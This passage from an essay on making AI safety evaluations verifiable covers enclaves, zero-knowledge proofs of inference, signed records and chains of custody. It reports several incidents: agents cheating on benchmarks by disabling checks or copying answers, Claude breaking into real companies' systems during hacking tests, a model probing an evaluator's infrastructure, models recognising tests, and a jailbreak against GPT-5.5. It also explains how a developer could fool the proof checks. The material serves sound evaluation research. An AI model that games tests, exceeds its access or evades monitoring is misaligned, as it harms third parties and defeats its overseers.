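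One remedy is to use a host that neither party controls, with guards or cameras that both accept. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to produce matching reports. But a thief would need to break only one to steal the weights or the test, so this option suits tests whose contents are less sensitive.

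### The weights that customers use

An enclave can prove that the 500 answers came from weights with a specific hash but, like a replay, it can't show that the developer's customers get the same weights.

The third stage of Attestable Audits would close this gap. The developer would also serve its customers from enclaves, and each answer would come with a signed statement that includes the model's hash. A customer could compare that hash with the one in the published audit, and could show a regulator the statement for a harmful answer as proof that the audited model had produced it. This would be expensive because the enclaves would slow down all of the developer's traffic, not just a few tests.

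A cheaper option is for the developer to publish a signed statement giving the hash of the weights it serves. If the statement were false, an employee or a later inspection could expose it, but customers couldn't check it themselves.

An evaluation in an enclave that contains only the model's weights doesn't test the developer's system prompt, filters or routing, even if the weights match. If a filter in the public service blocks half of the 12 harmful answers, the rate for customers would be 1.2%, rather than the 2.4% measured in the enclave. For the evaluation to measure the public service, the developer would have to load these parts into the enclave too, so that the signed report covers them.

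## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an answer

Unlike an enclave's report, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the chip maker's keys or on who has physical access to the machine. The developer commits to its weights once, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check on an ordinary computer that the committed weights produced the answer, without learning anything about the weights. If all 500 answers in the safety test came with valid proofs, readers would know that one fixed model produced them, even if the developer ran it unsupervised on its own machines.

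### How such a proof works

1. The developer arranges its weights in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. This is the commitment.
2. It runs the model on a request and records the trace, which contains the intermediate numbers from the request to the last token.
3. It commits to the trace and computes a proof that each number follows from earlier ones and the committed weights.
4. A reader checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer.

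The reader can check the trace much faster than running the model because the proof encodes the trace as polynomials. A correct trace makes certain pairs of polynomials equal, and a wrong number makes at least one pair differ. The reader tests whether two polynomials are equal by comparing them at one random point. For example, 2x + 1 and 3x − 2 agree only at x = 3, so a random x almost always exposes the difference. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the point comes from 2¹²⁴ possible values, a false claim passes less than once in 10²⁸ tries.

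The developer calculates the random point by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It therefore can't choose the trace to suit the point, and readers can check the proof years later without contacting the developer.

Each proof reveals a few values that depend on the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without secrecy and estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would together reveal a model's weights. A zero-knowledge system mixes fresh random numbers into every proof, so a reader can learn nothing about the weights from the revealed values.

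### Cost and rounding

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues proposed that a developer with secret weights use such proofs to show its model's score on a public test. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages.) The same year, a system called zkLLM generated proofs for answers from language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, on a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

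Long answers were still impractical to prove with some systems in January 2025, when Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to check. Proving has since become much faster. Sable can prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. This still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

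The other obstacle is rounding. These systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while developers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. The proofs therefore cover an integer version of the model, which can behave differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On a school mathematics test, the integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2%, compared with 93.9% for the original. Its style changed much more, with 527 of its 1,319 answers starting with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 of the original's. A refusal rate could shift in the same way even if the test stayed the same.

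A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg built software for this. It generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user and 79% as fast for 32 users. A company that hosts open models could reasonably accept that slowdown. A frontier developer would also have to accept the lost accuracy and replace much of its serving software.

Anthropic open-sourced its FlashProve system in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service or an attacker has swapped the model. FlashProve hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

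FlashProve also uses an integer version, and by default each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser rule. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that an answer cut short passes as a shorter answer. In a safety test, a developer could therefore cut an answer off just before it became harmful. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which describes FlashProve fairly.

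### Spot checks on the model as served

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to remove the integer version altogether. Despite the name, the system comes from an independent researcher, not from Anthropic. It divides the model's work into blocks, such as one multiplication by a table of weights, and proves only a random sample of them:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden system prompts and rule for choosing tokens.
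2. It serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while extra code records what goes into and comes out of each block.
3. After the answer is complete, the developer commits to this recording.
4. Random numbers select some blocks and some tokens. Blocks that need more computing are more likely to come up.
5. The developer proves that each selected block's output fits its recorded inputs, within a rounding tolerance, and that the committed rule allows each selected token.

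Suppose the exact result of a block is 2, and its number format permits a rounding error of 0.4%. A recorded output of 2.006 would pass, and one of 2.05 would fail. Real tolerances depend on the operation and its inputs. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. When Song tried to check whole layers at once, the guaranteed tolerance became so wide that the check was useless.

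In tests on five models, about 1.85 million honest matrix and expert blocks all passed. But a default PyTorch setting produced honest results up to 39 times outside the tolerance. A developer that left it on would fail its own checks, so the serving software has to match the committed tolerances.

If a fraction s of the computation is bad, k random samples include at least one bad block with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For example, if a substitute model did 30% of the work, ten samples would detect the substitution with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

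That is too weak if the developer can try again. When the samples come from a hash of the developer's own commitment, the developer can change a salt to get new samples, and in this example would succeed after about 35 attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a related system that can handle a 70-billion-parameter model but proves only a few blocks of it. Song reports that a cheat could find favourable samples in that system in 12.5 milliseconds.

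FlashProve-Next therefore takes many more samples. If half the computation is bad, each sample halves the chance that it goes undetected. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts and still keep the overall risk below 2⁻⁴⁰, the system needs 64 + 40 samples, plus one to leave room for other errors, which makes 105. It draws 105 samples each from the blocks that read the input, the blocks that generate the answer, and the tokens, for a total of 315.

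An evaluator can reduce this number by supplying the random seed after recording the developer's commitment, because the developer then can't search for a favorable sample on its own. If the error target is also loosened, 51 samples from each group are enough, or 153 in total.

### How much can deviate

These numbers assume a threshold of one half. Below it the formal guarantee stops, but the chance of detection falls gradually. A single bad sample makes the proof fail, so if 49% of the tokens were false, 51 samples would all miss them less than once in 100 trillion tries. Song therefore overstates the weakness in saying that a developer could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every answer and still pass.

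Small deviations are the real problem for a safety test. Suppose a model would start a 200-token answer with "Sure", but the developer forces it to start with "Sorry". The model then writes the rest of the refusal itself, so only one token in 200 is false. The default setting would catch this 1 − 0.995⁵¹, or 23%, of the time. A lower threshold requires more samples, which improves the odds but costs more:

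| Threshold | Samples per answer | Samples with an evaluator's seed | Proving cost | Chance of catching one false token in 200, with an evaluator's seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 153 | 1× | 23% |
| 30% | 615 | 300 | 2× | 39% |
| 20% | 981 | 477 | 3.1× | 55% |
| 10% | 2,073 | 1,008 | 6.6× | 81% |

The odds of detection also improve over many answers. If the developer forced refusals in 12 of the 500 answers, the default setting would catch at least one about 95% of the time, provided the evaluator demanded a proof for every answer. A version for safety tests could also always check the first few tokens, since refusals usually start there.

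Cheats can also exploit the definition of a bad block. Any weight multiplied by zero gives zero, so a block whose inputs are all zeros passes without any real work. Song skipped every other layer of a small model this way, which saved 38% of the computing while only about 0.01% of it counted as bad. The system now also counts work as bad if it depends on a bad block nearby. A more elaborate version of the trick could still skip an estimated 70% of the work of reading a long prompt. Song excludes it as too exotic and hasn't measured its effect on answers.

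### From a small model to a frontier agent

Song's full proof of one answer used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, and 153 samples. It took 450 seconds of GPU proving and 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The proof is 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor checked it in 10.8 seconds. The paper's 10-millisecond figure is for a tiny test calculation.

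In a separate trial with 12 samples, the checker accepted an honest answer and rejected 13 attacks, including altered weights, a changed system prompt and an edited answer. Song also proved an answer from a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples. A demonstration with a 30-billion-parameter model covered only part of the calculation and didn't connect that part to the answer the user received.

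| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of one proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 135 MiB | Integer version; no secrecy for the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Integer version; checks one token by default |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | One answer in 570 s | 8 MiB | Full proofs only for small models; may miss small changes |

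Proving every answer in a short test is already practical with the faster systems. If each request and answer fitted into FlashProve's 1,024-token window, one GPU could produce 500 proofs for Llama 4 Maverick in about an hour and a quarter. With FlashProve-Next, the same number would take more than three days for a model several hundred times smaller. Song proposes proving only a random 1% of answers, which roughly doubles a developer's total computation. That could deter a provider that cheats constantly, but it is too little for the safety test. If 12 of the 500 answers were falsified, five randomly chosen proofs would include at least one of them only about 11% of the time.

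Long agent runs are much harder to prove, because the model compares each new token with the text before it. Sable can prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but one sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. At the slower rate, proving a 100-million-token run, the limit in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, would take about 28 days on one GPU. This estimate is for a 32-billion-parameter model and holds only if the agent never has to read more than 16,384 tokens at once.

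Long texts also weaken FlashProve-Next's checks. At about 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew which earlier tokens mattered least could skip roughly a third of the computation without exceeding the tolerance. A proof also does not show that an outside tool returned true results to the agent.

Evaluators should therefore start with short tests of open-weight models on rented endpoints. The weights are public, so Sable's lack of secrecy does no harm, and anyone can recompute the commitment from the downloaded files. Such a test would directly expose a host that serves a different model. For a long hacking run, an evaluator could ask for proofs of only the few answers that contain the decisive commands. The proofs would show that the model wrote those commands in response to the recorded text, which rerunning the commands would not show.

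For closed models, the greatest benefit would come from using one public commitment for all users, including the evaluator. If a developer had to prove that the committed model produced randomly chosen customers' answers as well as the evaluator's, it couldn't secretly give the evaluator a more cautious model. FlashProve-Next's commitment also covers hidden system prompts, but a separate filter or fallback model would need its own commitment.

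A valid proof for each of the 500 answers wouldn't show that the evaluator had reported every run, so the test would also need a registered plan and a count of requests.

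## What valid signatures and proofs leave unproved

Each kind of cryptographic evidence supports a narrow statement, and only if the reader accepts certain assumptions.

| Evidence | What follows if it verifies | What the reader must assume | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the evaluation record | Someone with the evaluator's key signed exactly these bytes | Only the evaluator can use the key | That the record is true, or that the test ever ran |
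| Timestamp on the plan | The plan existed by the stated time | The timestamping service is honest and its key is safe | That the test came later, or that it was the first attempt |
| Log entry for the plan or result | The entry is in the log, and nobody can alter or remove it without detection | Independent witnesses compare the log's roots | That the entry is true, or that the evaluator logged every run |
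| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip measured software with these hashes as the enclave started; any output signed under the same report came from that software | The chip maker's keys are secret, the firmware is sound, and nobody has extracted the chip's own keys | That the software does what the evaluator says, or that customers get the same weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this answer to this request, within the proof system's tolerance and error rate | The proof system and its code are sound | That the request was a good test, or that the grade is right |

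### A false 2.4% that passes every check

Suppose the evaluator registers its plan, runs the 500-request test once inside an enclave, gets a zero-knowledge proof for every answer, then signs and logs the record. But a bug in its harness passes only the first 200 characters of each answer to the grader, which finds 12 harmful answers. Another 48 open with a paragraph of warnings and then give full instructions, so the correct count is 60, or 12%.

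Every check passes. The evaluator signed the results, the plan predates the run, the enclave loaded the declared harness, which contains the bug, and the proofs show that the model wrote all 500 answers. Anyone who recomputes the score with the same harness also gets 12. A reader would find the fault only by comparing a full answer with the text that reached the grader.

Bousetouane states a similar limit for his own record format. A successful check shows that the record is intact and follows from the evidence supplied, but not that the evidence came from a real run or that the conclusions are true. In his demonstration, someone changes a recommendation from "block" to "pass" in a finished record, and three checks fail. The same checks would succeed if the "pass" followed from false evidence, just as SolarWinds' customers saw a valid signature on a tampered update.

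### Environments that don't match their description

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that six runs of its hacking tests had reached the open internet. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it used, knew this was false.

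In four of the runs, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and broke into that company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that 15 real computers installed.

A signed record of these runs could have been accurate in every field and still misled readers. It would have contained the exact system prompt, but the prompt's hash proves only what the evaluator told the model. A container's hash covers the files inside it, not the network it is connected to. Hardware attestation would have helped only if the measured software itself blocked outgoing connections.

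Evaluators can reduce this risk by measuring the environment instead of just describing it. A small program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address before and during the run, and the signed record could include each attempt and its result. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Keeping network logs is also useful because they can show connections that nobody thought to test.

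A setup error can also make a test easier. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a setup error had given it extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this advantage among the test's limits. The network also had no security team watching it.

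The result is still impressive. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted way in and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. But the 12 successes show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do from the starting point it actually had, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if both models had the same starting point.

If the saved environment gave the model more access than its specification allows, repeating the test from the same files wouldn't reveal the error. A second tester who loaded a copy with a matching hash would give the model the same extra access and probably get the same result. Someone has to compare the environment with its specification, for example by logging in with the model's account before the run and listing everything that account can reach.

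Other errors make a task impossible. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether agents can fix real software bugs, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, R&D World reported. Evaluators can catch many broken tasks by first running a known solution through the same environment and grader and keeping the result in the record. This check won't reveal unintended shortcuts, because the known solution doesn't use them.

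### Agents that cheat

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched old test transcripts for such shortcuts. They count it as cheating when a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the test checks. The model's intentions don't matter, because the score is misleading either way.

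| Test | The task | What some models did instead | Share of logs with a successful cheat, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a system and find a secret string | Looked up the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in an old version of a program | Read the fix in a newer version | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in an old version of a program | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
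| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Use a particular flaw to disrupt a server | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success.

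In Cybench, the secret string is marked correct even if the model copied it from a website. Recomputing the score from the transcripts would confirm such false successes. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that the model wrote the command that downloaded the string, but that command is not evidence of hacking ability.

The rates in the table are low, but they come from older models and include only the successful cheats that CAISI detected. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, for example, every model tried at least once to guess a secret string, and none guessed correctly. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, and that by July 2026 cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, where a setup error had made the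 task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, so reviewers have to look at what it did. When UK AISI's researchers asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several language models flag suspicious transcripts and people check the flags. The automated reviewers became much more reliable once they had each task's intended solution. CAISI also took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to package downloads and approved websites. In its CVE-Bench prompt, it now tells models that crashing the server without exploiting the intended vulnerability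 counts as a failure.

Restricting a model's internet access can change its scores substantially. According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluation company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many public tests and their answers. But blocking all internet access may make a model appear less capable than it would be in a real attack, since human hackers look things up.

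An evaluation record should include the task's rules, the reviewers' instructions and every decision to disqualify a successful attempt. Even then, reviewers can miss a form of cheating they've never seen. UK AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, but says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected.

### Whether the score means what its name suggests

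A test can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability or behaviour the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model tests from papers at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

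About a fifth of the papers didn't define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the reviewers cite "harmlessness" as an example. This is a serious problem for the 500-request test. One evaluator might count a general explanation of how a poison works as harmful, while another might count only usable instructions. Both could sign accurate records and publish very different rates under the same heading.

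The choice of questions matters too. More than a quarter of the tests relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because calculators aren't allowed. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. If most of the 500 requests came from an old public list of poisons, the 2.4% would be weak evidence about computer break-ins.

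These percentages describe academic papers published up to 2024, so they may not apply to professional safety evaluators. The exact figures are also uncertain, because when two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Still, the weaknesses are common enough that readers shouldn't assume a test is valid.

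Evaluators can define "harmful" in the registered plan, list the subjects the test leaves out, and draw requests at random from each subject it covers. They can also compare several tests of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes applying methods from psychology to the many tests meant to measure mathematical reasoning. If a model does well on one test and badly on the others, the high score may reflect something peculiar to that test. For the safety test, a second team could write its own 500 requests from the same definition and check whether both sets rank several models in the same order.

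### Requests the model has seen before

A double-blind run, such as the pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced, stops the developer from collecting the requests during that run, but it can't undo an earlier leak. If the evaluator had sent the same 500 requests through an ordinary endpoint last year, the developer could have trained on them before the enclave started, and the hardware attestation would look the same.

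Models are more likely to have encountered public tests before. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from security flaws found in the previous three months. Prior exposure could explain some of that gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

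For the safety test, the evaluator could write 500 new requests with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, then shuffle them with the old ones. Suppose the model gave five harmful answers to the old requests and 25 to the new ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so a leak would be a likely explanation. The new requests would also give a fairer estimate of the rate of harmful answers, 5% instead of 1%.

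OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before the model starts work on it. The evaluator should also record the history of every request, including who has seen it and which endpoints have received it. A timestamp helps here only if the evaluator wrote the requests after the model's training ended, and the developer would have to supply the date training ended.

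### Weak attempts and recognised tests

A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the evaluator didn't try hard enough. In the hacking test described earlier, performance was still rising at the highest token limit UK AISI tried. OpenAI says such a score should count as performance under those conditions, not as the model's maximum. The harness also affects scores. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness preserved the relevant parts of a long task's history.

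OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own agent software. This is sensible advice, but it means the developer supplies part of the software used to test its model. Evaluators should also publish results from their own harness.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. An attack that costs $50 per attempt and works 5% of the time costs $1,000 per success on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI suggests reporting this cost alongside the success rate.

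Safeguards can also look stronger than they are. UK AISI's testers found a way of phrasing requests, called a jailbreak, that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation. An evaluator who sent only plain requests would have missed this weakness. The 2.4% in the 500-request test likewise comes from plain requests, each sent once, so a report shouldn't present it as the rate a determined attacker could expect.

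Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The nonprofit Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 tests in which it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. In 52% of the samples, however, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test, compared with none of the control samples. Apollo found little evidence of deliberate underperformance, but the experiment can't show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

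A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. After the internet incidents, Anthropic simulated the one involving the malicious package. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using these rates to predict what they would do on the real internet.

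Evaluators can make test requests resemble ordinary ones, read the model's reasoning where the developer allows it, and report how often the model mentions being tested. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, just as the models UK AISI tested often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) includes test recognition among its reasons for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. With that access, they could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in the company's everyday work.

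### Do signatures make bad tests more convincing?

Critics could object that cryptographic evidence makes poor tests look more trustworthy than they are. Few readers will study what each kind of evidence proves, and many will assume that "verified" means the finding is correct. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed independence rules, which he thinks make evaluations captured by the industry look independent. Cryptography also takes time and money that an evaluator could spend on writing better requests.

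The objection is stronger when the requests are secret. If an evaluator publishes a Merkle root instead of its 500 requests, readers have proof that the requests haven't changed but can't judge whether they are any good.

Defenders can reply that mistakes are easier to find and correct when the evaluator keeps a fixed record that others can inspect. For example, SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find later bug fixes in a project's version history. Because the test's public leaderboard kept the logs of past submissions, outsiders could assess how much this had affected the results. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had allowed.

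Stored transcripts were just as important in Anthropic's case. The company began its review on 23 July and found the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models' training. It later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic then concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and published the transcript so that others could check.

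These cases support the reply, but the useful records were the stored transcripts, and none of these accounts credits a signature. They also show that a record helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August because its first search missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic held the transcripts and had an interest in how outsiders interpreted them. If it had logged a signed list of runs and their hashes each day, METR, which is investigating the incidents, could confirm that it had received every listed transcript in its original form. Storage alone can't provide that check. The list might also have helped Anthropic notice that its first search was incomplete.

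The objection therefore holds for results whose evidence no independent party can read, but it is much weaker when outsiders can inspect the transcripts. Evaluators who keep their tests secret can let an independent reviewer read everything and, as CAISI suggests, publish a representative subset of the tasks.

Websites that display signed safety scores can be more careful with the word "verified". Bousetouane's records list what the evaluation couldn't establish, and his software rejects any summary of legal or policy requirements that uses the word "compliant". Similarly, a website could state beside the tick that the evaluator vouches for the record but nobody else has checked the grades.

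## A full chain of custody for one evaluation

A chain of custody records who held a piece of evidence at each moment and what they did with it. Police keep one for a blood sample so a court can rely on the laboratory's result. For the 500-request safety test, the chain begins before the first request and continues until the result expires.

### Eleven steps

The procedure needs an evaluator, a developer, a log operator and a second party that is independent of the evaluator and the developer.

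| Step | Who acts | File | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree terms | Evaluator and developer | Signed agreement on the claim to test, access, pay, redaction and publication | Readers compare the published terms with the report |
| 2. Fix the model | Developer | Signed statement with hashes of the weights, hidden system prompt, filters and routing rules | Anyone who later replays the model or attests an enclave compares the hashes |
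| 3. Fix the test | Evaluator | Plan with the Merkle root of the 500 requests, the grader, the number of runs and the formula | Readers compare the plan with the record |
| 4. Log both | Log operator | Two receipts | Anyone verifies the receipts; witnesses compare the log's roots |
| 5. Run | Evaluator | Raw transcripts, with a number in each request that depends on the plan's receipt | The second party recalculates the numbers |
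| 6. Sign and countersign | Evaluator, then developer | Signed evaluation record, with the developer's signed count of requests | The second party compares the two counts |
| 7. Disclose | Evaluator | Separate packages for the public, an accredited reviewer and a regulator | Each recipient checks its files against the same signed root |
| 8. Recompute | Second party | Signed recomputation | The total is 12 out of 500, and a random sample of the grades holds up |
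| 9. Retest | Second party | New transcripts and grades for 100 random requests | The score agrees within the margin in the plan |
| 10. Link to the deployed version | Developer | Signed statement that customers get the committed version | Outsiders test the endpoint or replay a sample of customers' answers |
| 11. Expire, correct or withdraw | Evaluator | New log entry that points to the old one | Readers look for later entries before they rely on the result |

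The developer has to commit to one version of its model before it receives any requests. Otherwise, it could read them and then choose a more cautious version.

The plan should also declare any trial runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, label each log with its purpose, and adjust prompts on items that aren't used for the final score. Suppose the evaluator tests its harness with 60 spare requests, then sends the 500 with seven retries. The developer will count 567 requests, and readers who don't know about the 60 may suspect a hidden run.

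The developer's countersignature should confirm only the number of requests and the model version that answered them. If the developer also had to endorse the finding, it could block an unwelcome result by refusing to sign. The agreement can set a deadline of, say, five working days, after which the evaluator publishes anyway and reports the refusal.

### What the agreement has to settle

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that contracts settle access, security, independence and legal protection before evaluators start work inside a developer's offices, as contracts do when companies hire someone to test their computer security. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control. It would give a company a limited time to redact a report, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy,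 security or public safety.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI for a six-week pilot gives the developer more power than that. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for any non-public information to be redacted. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

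Such terms would leave gaps in a public log. If an evaluator registered a plan for an internal model and then published nothing, readers would suspect it of hiding a bad result. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator log "result withheld under the contract".

Redactions can be made visible too. The evaluator can build a salted Merkle tree from the passages of the full report, sign the root, and print a hash in place of each passage the developer removes. Readers could then count the removed passages, and the board's committee could confirm that its complete copy has the same root. This would improve on current practice. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* notes that it leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

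The agreement also has to state the claim under test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For the 500-request test, the claim could be that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of plain requests of this kind. Twelve harmful answers support that claim because the upper bound of the 95% interval is 4.1%.

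Some claims are harder to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about a model's attempts to subvert its developers:

- Training didn't reward such attempts.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards them.
- The model never made one during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about them.

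Harmless transcripts can't prove the third claim, however many there are, but a single genuine counterexample can refute it. Signing is therefore especially valuable to an evaluator who finds a counterexample, because the developer can't easily dismiss a signed transcript as a forgery.

### Disclosure, recomputation and retest

The public can see the score, the plan, the contract terms, the counts and the hashes. An accredited reviewer also gets the requests and transcripts, and a regulator gets everything, including the salts and the unredacted report. If no accreditation scheme exists, the parties can name a reviewer in the agreement.

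Evaluators already separate some of this material. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute's advice to withhold test items also covers details of jailbreaks. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. It also compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on a reserve set that it shares with nobody.

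The second party should use its own harness and grader for the retest, so it doesn't repeat the evaluator's mistakes. It should also choose the 100 requests with a public random number that appears only after the evaluator has signed the record, so nobody can predict them.

If the true rate was 12%, as with the harness bug described earlier, the retest would find six or more harmful answers about 98% of the time. If the 2.4% was correct, it would find that many only about 3% of the time. But a small retest is much worse at catching small errors. If the true rate was 4.2%, it would find six or more only about a quarter of the time.

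### Three levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can show | Who readers must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint only | The answers came from the developer's server after the plan was public, and the score follows from them | The developer, to serve its real model; the evaluator and any notary, not to forge answers together | Staff time, and lasting doubt about which model answered |
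| Replay by a trusted holder of the weights | The recorded answers fit these weights, this hidden prompt and these random seeds | The holder, to guard the weights and report honestly; the developer, to hand over the version customers get | Secure storage and computers for the weights |
| Enclave | The agreed software ran the committed weights on the committed requests | The chip's maker, the host and whoever reviewed the code | Code review and legal work |

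Replay is the best choice for high-stakes tests if both sides can agree on who holds the weights, because the holder can also check a sample of customers' answers. An enclave is better if the developer won't give anyone the weights, provided the developer doesn't also run the machine.

An evaluator with an ordinary account can complete steps 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11 now, and steps 8 and 9 with a second party. It can sign its own record, use a notary to show where the answers came from, and check the endpoint for changes. It can't pin the model's version or learn how many requests the developer counted.

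An evaluator who works without an agreement with the developer faces legal risks. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. An evaluator with an ordinary account has no such promise unless the developer offers one publicly.

### Signing keys and hazardous transcripts

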